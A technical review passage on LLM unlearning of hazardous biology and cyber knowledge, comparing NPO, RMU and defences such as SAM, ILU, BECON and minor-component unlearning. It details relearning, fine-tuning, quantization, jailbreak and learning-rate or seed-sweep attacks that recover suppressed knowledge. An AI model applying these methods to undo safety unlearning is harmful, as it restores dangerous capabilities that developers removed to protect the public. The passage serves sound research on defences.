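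NPO was tested with two retain terms, the KL penalty and a penalty on the squared difference (MSE) between the log-probabilities of the unlearned and original models. The hazardous score here is the average of the biology and cyber scores, which was 54.4% for the original model.

| Version of Zephyr-7B | Hazardous accuracy | MMLU | MMLU with the inserted name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.4% | 58.4% | 59.8% |
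| NPO with KL | 27.2% | 55.8% | 29.4% |
| NPO with MSE | 26.2% | 56.2% | 43.2% |
| RMU | 28.2% | 56.8% | 47.3% |

These are some of the best NPO results on hazardous knowledge by the usual two measures. Both versions removed more than 90% of the hazardous margin and came within a point of RMU on MMLU. Dang and colleagues trained only three layers of the model, as RMU does, which fits the SimNPO paper's explanation for NPO's larger MMLU losses. The retain terms also differ from those in other studies, so the choice of layers may not fully explain the results.

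As the last column shows, inserting one particular virus name lowered the accuracy of NPO with the KL penalty almost to chance on questions about subjects such as history and law, a drop that isn't visible in the average. The name was always inserted as a wrong option, so the model couldn't have lost accuracy just by avoiding it. The name must have disrupted how the model handled the whole question. RMU's accuracy also fell, but less than that of either version of NPO.

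The model answers the same history question correctly once the virus name is removed, so it has not forgotten the history. WMDP's biology questions contain many such names, so some of the wrong answers behind a low WMDP score may come from the same disruption rather than from lost knowledge.

Dang and colleagues compare unlearning to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. In their account, unlearning teaches the model to produce disrupted activations whenever hazardous words appear, and leaves the knowledge in place. They argue that this holds for NPO as well as RMU. Suppose that **z** is the activations on a hazardous text *y*, and **v** is small random noise with variance μ. Averaged over the noise, the model's prediction error ℓ is roughly

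$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf v}\big[\ell(y\mid \mathbf z+\mathbf v)\big]\approx \ell(y\mid \mathbf z)+\frac{\mu}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\nabla^2_{\mathbf z}\,\ell(y\mid \mathbf z)\big)$$

The last term measures how sharply the error curves upward around **z**. If it is positive, noise in the activations raises the error, as NPO's loss does. They infer from this that NPO in effect adds noise to the activations.

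The derivation shows that noise raises a model's error, but error can rise in many other ways. It also assumes small noise, whereas RMU pushes activations towards a vector that is much larger than usual. Dang and colleagues hold that current methods, including NPO, hide knowledge instead of erasing it, while Łucki and colleagues see signs of a deeper change in NPO. The direction tests suggest that RMU and NPO work differently, since the same kind of edit restored all of the knowledge after RMU but less than half after NPO. They don't settle whether NPO erased the rest.

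Adding random noise to the activations on ordinary text during training reduced the damage. It raised the score in the last column from 29.4% to 48.0% for NPO with the KL penalty and from 43.2% to 46.3% with MSE. Scores for hazardous knowledge also rose slightly, and models trained this way seemed to relearn it faster. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that the noise does not erase anything either.

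### Jailbreaks on Llama

In their benchmark study, Fan and colleagues ran the improved prompt search against twelve methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO generally resisted it better than RMU and its relatives. The refusal-based methods varied most, from ELM, which had almost no resistance, to IDK+AP, which hardly changed under attack.

Fan and colleagues suggest that models unlearned with NPO and related methods may resist jailbreaks because unlearning has degraded their ability to generate text. That is plausible, because the NPO model's written answers were incoherent, and it is hard to find a prompt that elicits a coherent reply from such a model. But this damage is unlikely to explain all of the resistance, because the NPO version of Zephyr-7B that Łucki and colleagues tested had kept much more of its general ability and still resisted prompts somewhat better than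 the RMU version.

A method's resistance to jailbreaks also correlated more strongly with its resistance to further training on the forget set than with its resistance to training on unrelated tasks. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the hazardous material used in both jailbreaks and forget-set training. Broken models might produce the same pattern, since neither attack changes them much.

### Quantization

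Companies and hobbyists often quantize models to run them on cheaper hardware. This changes every weight slightly, which can accidentally undo unlearning. On the books part of MUSE, Fan and colleagues scored how closely a model's answers matched the facts it was supposed to forget. The model unlearned with NPO scored 2.1 at full precision and at eight bits, but 30.3 at four bits.

On WMDP biology, the same compression did not raise accuracy. The NPO version of Llama stayed at 28% at both eight and four bits, and the RMU version went from 27% to 26%. On Qwen2.5-14B, four-bit NPO stayed at 36%, and RMU fell from 32% to 29%. The results probably differ because rounding erases small changes to the weights, and suppressing a whole field of biology takes larger changes than suppressing a few books, but Fan and colleagues did not test this.

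This reassures developers about one common accident, but it is poor evidence that the knowledge is gone, because the RMU models also passed and other tests recover most of their knowledge.

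## Do versions of NPO built to resist relearning hold up?

Plain NPO can lose nearly all of its effect after the model is trained on a few dozen hazardous papers. Sharpness-aware NPO, invariance regularization and BECON try to make the forgetting last by adding to NPO's loss. A fourth method, minor-component unlearning, works on activations and doesn't use NPO, but the paper introducing it includes a hard test of sharpness-aware NPO. Three of the four papers report one minus the accuracy on hazardous questions, so their figures are converted back to accuracy below.

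### Sharpness-aware NPO

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, treat relearning as a contest between a developer and an attacker who can change the weights slightly. The developer trains the model to keep its forget loss low even after the worst such change:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta+\delta)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

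Here δ is the attacker's change to the weights and ρ is its greatest allowed length. For a small ρ, the worst change points straight along the gradient of the forget loss, so the software can compute it in one step. To first order, the developer then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta)+\rho\,\lVert\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta)\rVert.$$

The second term favours weights where small changes barely affect the forget loss, so a few steps of relearning should undo little of the unlearning. This technique, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), comes from earlier work on helping models generalise.

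Fan and colleagues tested it on Zephyr-7B, along with four other ways of smoothing the loss. Random smoothing averages the loss over random weight changes. The gradient penalty adds the second term above directly. Curvature regularization penalizes fast changes in the gradient, and weight averaging combines the weights from several stages of training. The table gives accuracy in percent on the WMDP biology questions after relearning on samples from the forget set. An epoch is one pass through those samples.

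| Version of Zephyr-7B | MMLU | After unlearning | 20 samples, 1 epoch | 40 samples, 1 epoch | 60 samples, 1 epoch | 20 samples, 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44 | 26 | 43 | 61 | 63 | 63 |
| NPO with SAM | 42 | 26 | 30 | 50 | 55 | 41 |
| NPO with random smoothing | 41 | 26 | 35 | 50 | 59 | 58 |
| NPO with curvature regularization | 43 | 25 | 38 | 56 | 57 | 48 |
| NPO with gradient penalty | 45 | 27 | 39 | 56 | 57 | 57 |
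| NPO with weight averaging | 46 | 26 | 31 | 55 | 60 | 57 |

SAM helps most against the weakest attack. Measured against the original model's accuracy of about 64%, the undefended model regained 45% of its lost accuracy after 20 samples, and the SAM version regained 11%. After 60 samples, they had regained 97% and 76%. SAM lowered MMLU accuracy by two points, on top of the roughly 14 points this model had already lost to plain NPO. The defended version therefore keeps roughly half of the original's margin above chance, so some of its resistance to relearning may come from damage to the model.

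The flatness argument doesn't guarantee the method's success against relearning attacks of fifteen or more steps, which is an experimental finding. Fan and colleagues set ρ, the length of the weight changes that the training guards against, to 0.01, because a tenth of that gave little protection and ten times as much hindered the unlearning. At a learning rate of 1×10⁻⁵, the first AdamW update changes almost every weight by about 1×10⁻⁵. Over seven billion weights, this adds up to a change of length 0.8, about eighty times ρ. The training therefore guards against changes far smaller than a single step of a realistic attack.

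The derivation also assumes that the attacker directly raises NPO's forget loss, whereas real relearning lowers the ordinary prediction error. NPO's gradient fades as a text becomes unlikely, so its loss can be nearly flat where the prediction error is still steep. Fan and colleagues plotted the prediction error around each model and found it much smoother in the defended versions, but they used random directions rather than the gradient, which an attacker follows.

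The gradient penalty is the same loss as SAM to first order, but after three epochs the model trained with it was back at 57%, while the SAM model was at 41%. Either flatness isn't the whole reason for SAM's advantage or the two runs used penalties of different strength.

SAM also improved GradDiff and RMU. RMU kept more general ability (57% on MMLU, against about 45% for the NPO and GradDiff versions) but resisted relearning less well than NPO with SAM. Fan and colleagues attribute the weaker resistance to RMU changing only three layers, while an attacker can change them all. Optimised prompts considerably raised the plain NPO model's accuracy but did not weaken the unlearning from NPO with SAM.

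### Invariance regularization

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, designed invariant LLM unlearning (ILU) to prevent accidental recovery when customers fine-tune a model on ordinary tasks. It adds a penalty computed on one ordinary task, *D*:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\Big\lVert\nabla_{w}\,\ell(w\circ\theta;D)\big|_{w=1}\Big\rVert^2$$

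$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}}$ is NPO or RMU with its retain loss, ℓ is the prediction error on the ordinary task, and *w* is a single number that scales the model's output. The penalty is zero when changing *w* slightly from 1 would not reduce the error on *D*. This tests only one kind of change, but fine-tuning such a model on the task should do less to move its weights back toward their values before unlearning. The idea comes from invariant risk minimization, a method for training models whose predictions stay accurate across different kinds of data.

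Wang and colleagues used the GSM8K arithmetic problems as the ordinary task. They then fine-tuned the unlearned models on each of six tasks (arithmetic, news topics, film reviews, commonsense puzzles, sentence pairs and paraphrases) until accuracy on the new task stopped improving. The table shows biology accuracy in percent. The score after ordinary fine-tuning is an average over the six tasks and three points in each run (a quarter of the way through, halfway and the end).

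| Version | MMLU | After unlearning | After ordinary fine-tuning | After 60 hazardous samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, NPO | 56.7 | 48 | 53 | 63 |
| Zephyr-7B, NPO with ILU | 55.5 | 44 | 44 | 50 |
| Zephyr-7B, NPO with SAM | not listed | 44 | not listed | 46 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 57.5 | 32 | 58 | 64 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU with ILU | 57.6 | 32 | 35 | 46 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, NPO | 56.8 | 27 | 39 | not listed |
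| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, NPO with ILU | 57.7 | 27 | 30 | not listed |

The paper's headline gain of 23% is over RMU and is in percentage points (58% down to 35%). For NPO on the same model the gain is nine points, and four of them were there before any fine-tuning, because unlearning had removed more knowledge from the ILU version. It had not removed much from either version, since an accuracy of 48% leaves well over half of Zephyr-7B's margin above chance.

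The Llama result is better evidence. Both versions start at 27%, compared with 72% for the original model. NPO regained about a quarter of that lost accuracy, and NPO with ILU regained about 7%. Adding ILU did not lower the MMLU score, although both versions scored around five points below the original. TAR, the tamper-resistant method, matched ILU's resistance but took 7,442 minutes (a little over five days) to train, compared with 118 minutes for ILU and 15 for plain NPO.

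Wang and colleagues also compared the directions in which unlearning and fine-tuning moved the weights. Fine-tuning moved the NPO model's weights partly back along the path that unlearning had taken (a cosine similarity of −0.41), but it moved the ILU model's weights almost at right angles to that path (0.09). This fits the claim that ILU separates the two kinds of change, though they report the comparison only for NPO on WMDP.

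Using three ordinary tasks in the penalty worked less well than using one and lowered the NPO version's MMLU score to 51.7%. Using the hazardous texts as *D* also worked less well, because the penalty then counteracts the unlearning.

RMU's collapse under ordinary fine-tuning contradicts the benchmark study, in which Qwen2.5-14B unlearned with RMU withstood fine-tuning on unrelated tasks. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model and trained it to convergence, and either difference could explain the conflicting results. RMU evidently does not resist fine-tuning on unrelated tasks in every setting.

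SAM resisted relearning from hazardous samples better than ILU, the method the paper proposes (46% against 50%, where lower is better). But the SAM scores differ between papers. After one epoch on 60 hazardous samples, the same base model with SAM scored 55% in the SAM paper and 46% in the ILU paper, although it had forgotten far more in the SAM paper before the attack.

### BECON

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) presents BECON, a method that works on the loss a relearner actually minimises, which is the prediction error on the hazardous text.

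The "plateau" part simulates one step of the attack and penalises any progress it makes. With $\theta_{\text{pert}}$ for the weights after that step,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{plateau}}=\sum_i w_i\big(\ell_i(\theta)-\ell_i(\theta_{\text{pert}})\big)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the prediction error on hazardous example *i* and the weights $w_i$ are larger for the examples that the step changes most. This keeps the attacker's gradient small.

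The other part raises the condition number, the ratio between the steepest and the gentlest curvature of the loss. A loss with a high condition number resembles a long ravine. Steps short enough to be safe against the steep walls make little progress along the floor. Nobody can compute this ratio exactly for billions of weights, so Nguyen and colleagues split each batch into small groups, calculate each group's average gradient $g_k$, and push the smallest squared gradient down and the largest up. The full loss for unlearning is

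$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}+\gamma\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}+\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{plateau}}+\lambda_2\min_k\lVert g_k\rVert^2-\lambda_3\max_k\lVert g_k\rVert^2.$$

They argue that earlier work on condition numbers relied on an upper bound, which can fall slowly even when training is fast. They prove a lower bound on how much of the loss remains after a given number of steps. This bound is high when the condition number is large and the gradients are small, and it falls as the attacker takes more steps or uses a larger learning rate. The proof assumes a bowl-shaped (strongly convex) loss and gradients computed over the whole dataset, neither of which holds for a language model.

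On Zephyr-7B, plain NPO and NPO with BECON both score 26% on biology before relearning. After three epochs of relearning, plain NPO rose to 51%, while the BECON version stayed at 26%. After relearning on 60 samples, plain NPO reached 63% and the BECON version 36%, so the BECON version regained about a quarter of the accuracy it had lost. These are the best relearning results for any version of NPO, and they are averaged over three random seeds.

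These results also come from a single, low learning rate of 1×10⁻⁵. The plain NPO model ended at 51% after three epochs here and at 63% in the SAM paper, from the same starting score, which suggests that the attack in this test was milder. The unlearning comparison reports hazardous accuracy but not MMLU, so the steady 26% could reflect a general collapse in the model's abilities instead of durable forgetting.

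Nguyen and colleagues measured general ability in a different experiment, where they used BECON to protect a safety-trained Llama-2-7B. The model lost half a point on MMLU, 4.6 points on a test of school science and 3.7 on a test of commonsense, and gained 3.6 on TruthfulQA. This suggests that BECON reduces general ability modestly, though this model had not gone through NPO.

### Minor components

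Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, asked which changes made by unlearning are easy to reverse. They recorded Llama-3.1-8B's activations on hazardous text and ranked the directions in which those activations vary, from most variable (the dominant components) to least (the minor components). Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU all changed mainly the dominant components, and relearning restored those first, often by more than 90%.

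Their theory gives the share of a change that relearning reverses along component *k* as roughly

$$1-\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T)$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that component, *T* is the number of relearning steps and *c* is a constant. A component with a hundredth of the variance takes a hundred times as many steps to restore. The formula comes from a linear approximation that holds for small changes to the weights.

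Minor-component unlearning (MCU) removes the average activation and the top components from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss, so that training mostly affects the remaining components. Xiao and colleagues added it to RMU and to MLP Breaking, which trains the model so that its MLP outputs on hazardous text no longer point in their original directions. They also combined it with CIR, a technique by Sondej and Yang that removes the most common directions from each weight update.

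The test follows Deeb and Roger's design. After unlearning the whole forget set, the researchers retrained the model on 80% of it for 100 epochs and tested it on questions about the other 20%. They measured accuracy as the average probability that the model assigned to the right answer, smoothed over ten epochs. They used the highest value in the run, which favours the attacker.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Biology: MMLU | Biology: after unlearning → after retraining | Cyber: MMLU | Cyber: after unlearning → after retraining |
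|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.1 | 64.0 | 65.1 | 57.6 |
| NPO | 51.9 | 25.9 → 66.7 | 60.6 | 23.9 → 57.1 |
| NPO with SAM | 53.4 | 29.2 → 61.9 | 60.1 | 27.7 → 57.7 |
| RMU | 45.5 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 52.8 | 28.7 → 54.6 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 64.8 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 65.0 | 20.2 → 37.2 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and SAM | 64.9 | 25.9 → 31.4 | 65.3 | 26.2 → 28.5 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 64.5 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 64.7 | 25.9 → 31.6 |

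After the attack, models unlearned using NPO with SAM recovered almost all of their hazardous biology knowledge and all of their hazardous cyber knowledge. The attack never trained on the tested facts, so this is the most direct evidence that NPO with SAM hides hazardous knowledge without removing it. These papers report no other cyber result for a version of NPO built to resist relearning.

The attack was much longer than the one to three epochs in the SAM paper, which explains at least part of the difference. Xiao and colleagues also had less reason than SAM's developers to tune SAM well. Each held-out set is small, with about 29 questions for biology and 41 for cyber.

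CIR seems to matter more than MCU. Adding MCU to RMU alone lowered biology accuracy after retraining only slightly, from 49.8% to 48.7%. On cyber, MLP Breaking with CIR and SAM did better than the version with MCU. All three CIR versions in the table stayed within a point of the original on MMLU. No version of NPO with near-chance hazardous accuracy has done so in these studies. It is unclear whether CIR would help NPO as much, since the researchers tested it only on methods that work on activations.

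### Comparing at the same hazardous accuracy

Different starting scores also distort these comparisons. In the biology column above, NPO regained 40.8 points and NPO with SAM regained 32.7. About three points of that eight-point gap exist because unlearning had lowered the SAM version's score less.

Xiao and colleagues controlled for starting accuracy in one pair of methods, MLP Breaking with CIR, with and without MCU. They saved each model after every epoch of unlearning, stopped both runs at the same limit on WikiText prediction error, attacked every saved copy, and compared copies with nearly equal hazardous accuracy before the attack. On cyber, accuracy started at 23.6% and 23.9% and rose to 38.9% without MCU and 32.6% with it. On biology, it started at 23.2% and 22.8% and rose to 29.6% without MCU and 25.4% with it. MCU still lowered accuracy after the attack by about four to six points.

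None of the NPO defences has been tested this way, but three comparisons happen to be matched. For SAM and BECON on Zephyr-7B, the defended and undefended models all start at 26%, and for ILU on Llama, both start at 27%. In the SAM and ILU comparisons, the defended and undefended models also score within two points of each other on MMLU. These defences' advantages over plain NPO are real for the attacks the researchers ran.

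### Trying more learning rates

If a defence shrinks the attacker's gradients, the attacker can compensate by taking bigger steps. AdamW does some of this automatically by rescaling gradients. High curvature should limit how large the steps can be, but only testing many learning rates can show how much protection that gives.

BECON's own experiments on Llama-2-7B include such a test, in which the attacker fine-tuned the protected model on harmful instructions and a moderation model counted the harmful replies. At 1×10⁻⁵, the learning rate in the WMDP test, 1% of replies were harmful. The share rose to 34% at five times that rate, 48% at ten times and 55% at fifty times. Training for longer also raised it, from 1% after five epochs to 27% after twenty and 50% after fifty. TAR and another defence, RepNoise, ended up at about the same level under the strongest attacks. Nguyen and colleagues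 conclude that BECON "slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it".

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) also found this pattern for unlearning. None of the defences it retested, including NPO and the sharpness-aware version, prevented relearning once the researchers had tried enough learning rates. BECON's WMDP score of 36% after 60 samples may therefore overstate its resistance, because it comes from the learning rate at which BECON looked strongest on Llama-2.

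Single runs can mislead here too. With RepNoise at a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁵, 10% of replies were harmful for one random seed, compared with 46% and 42% for two others. An attacker can try several seeds and keep the most successful one.

### What a defence can still claim

These defences make the removed knowledge harder to recover, but recovery still takes little data or training. In the SAM paper, the defended model scored 50% after training on 40 hazardous samples, while the undefended one scored 43% after 20, so doubling the data more than cancelled the defence. With 20 samples, three epochs on the defended model recovered about as much as one epoch on the undefended model. In BECON's set-up, 60 samples amount to fifteen weight updates. Anyone able to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model could easily run several times that many at half a dozen learning rates, and could check progress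 against the public WMDP questions.

The claim that these methods protect against accidental recovery is easier to defend, and the evidence is strongest for ILU. A customer who fine-tunes a model to sort news articles has no reason to search for the learning rate that restores its knowledge of virology. On Llama, ILU kept biology accuracy at 30% through ordinary fine-tuning, and average accuracy on the fine-tuning tasks was about the same as with plain NPO (85.8% against 85.5%). However, the biology score is an average over each fine-tuning run, and a customer would use the model from the end of the run. None of the six tasks involved biology, and fine-tuning on ordinary biology papers would be a harder test.

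The learning-rate problem is also less serious for a company that keeps the weights and sells fine-tuning as a service, because it can cap the learning rate and the number of epochs, whereas an attacker with published weights can choose both. A defence like BECON could hold within such caps.
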